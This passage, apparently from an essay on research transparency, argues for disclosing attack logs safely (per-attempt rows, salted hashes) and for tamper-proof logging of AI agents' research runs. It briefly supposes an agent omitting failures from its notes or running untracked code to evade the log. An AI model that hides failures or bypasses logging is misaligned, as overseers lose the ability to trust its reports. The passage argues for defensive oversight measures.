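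The strongest objection is that attack logs can be dangerous, since attackers could learn which prompts work from a file with thousands of attempts and their outcomes. But readers can assess the search without seeing the prompts. A team can publish a row for each attempt with a request number, the type of attack, the attempt number and the verdicts of the judge and any human reader. It can give the full log to the model's developer or a trusted evaluator, and publish a hash of it so that an auditor can later confirm that the file hasn't changed. The team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, since otherwise someone could confirm a guess at a short prompt by hashing the guess. If even the type of attack is sensitive, the totals for success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts are still much more informative than a single success rate.

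### When AI agents run the search

AI agents make a search easier to disclose because their work passes through software that can record it. A program around the agent can save every command, score and random seed, along with the time and the version of the data. Researchers then don't have to remember what was tried, and each extra try only adds a row to the log. The same program can also control access to the held-out data, for example by allowing only one test on it.

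The agent should not be able to edit or bypass the log. If it keeps its own notes, it may leave out failures, and if it can run code elsewhere, it can search without leaving a record. The log should also cover what the researchers do. A researcher who starts an agent five times with different instructions has run five searches, but the final session's log contains only one. The team needs to save every set of instructions and every abandoned session.

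Recording attempts takes little effort, so most of the work is in reading them. Few reviewers will go through all 1,601 attempts by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Programs can calculate the counts, score distributions and expected-best curves, but it takes judgement to decide whether two methods are really the same idea, or whether a resubmission was an attempt to get a luckier score. Another model could make these decisions first, and people could then check a random sample of them to estimate how often it is wrong.
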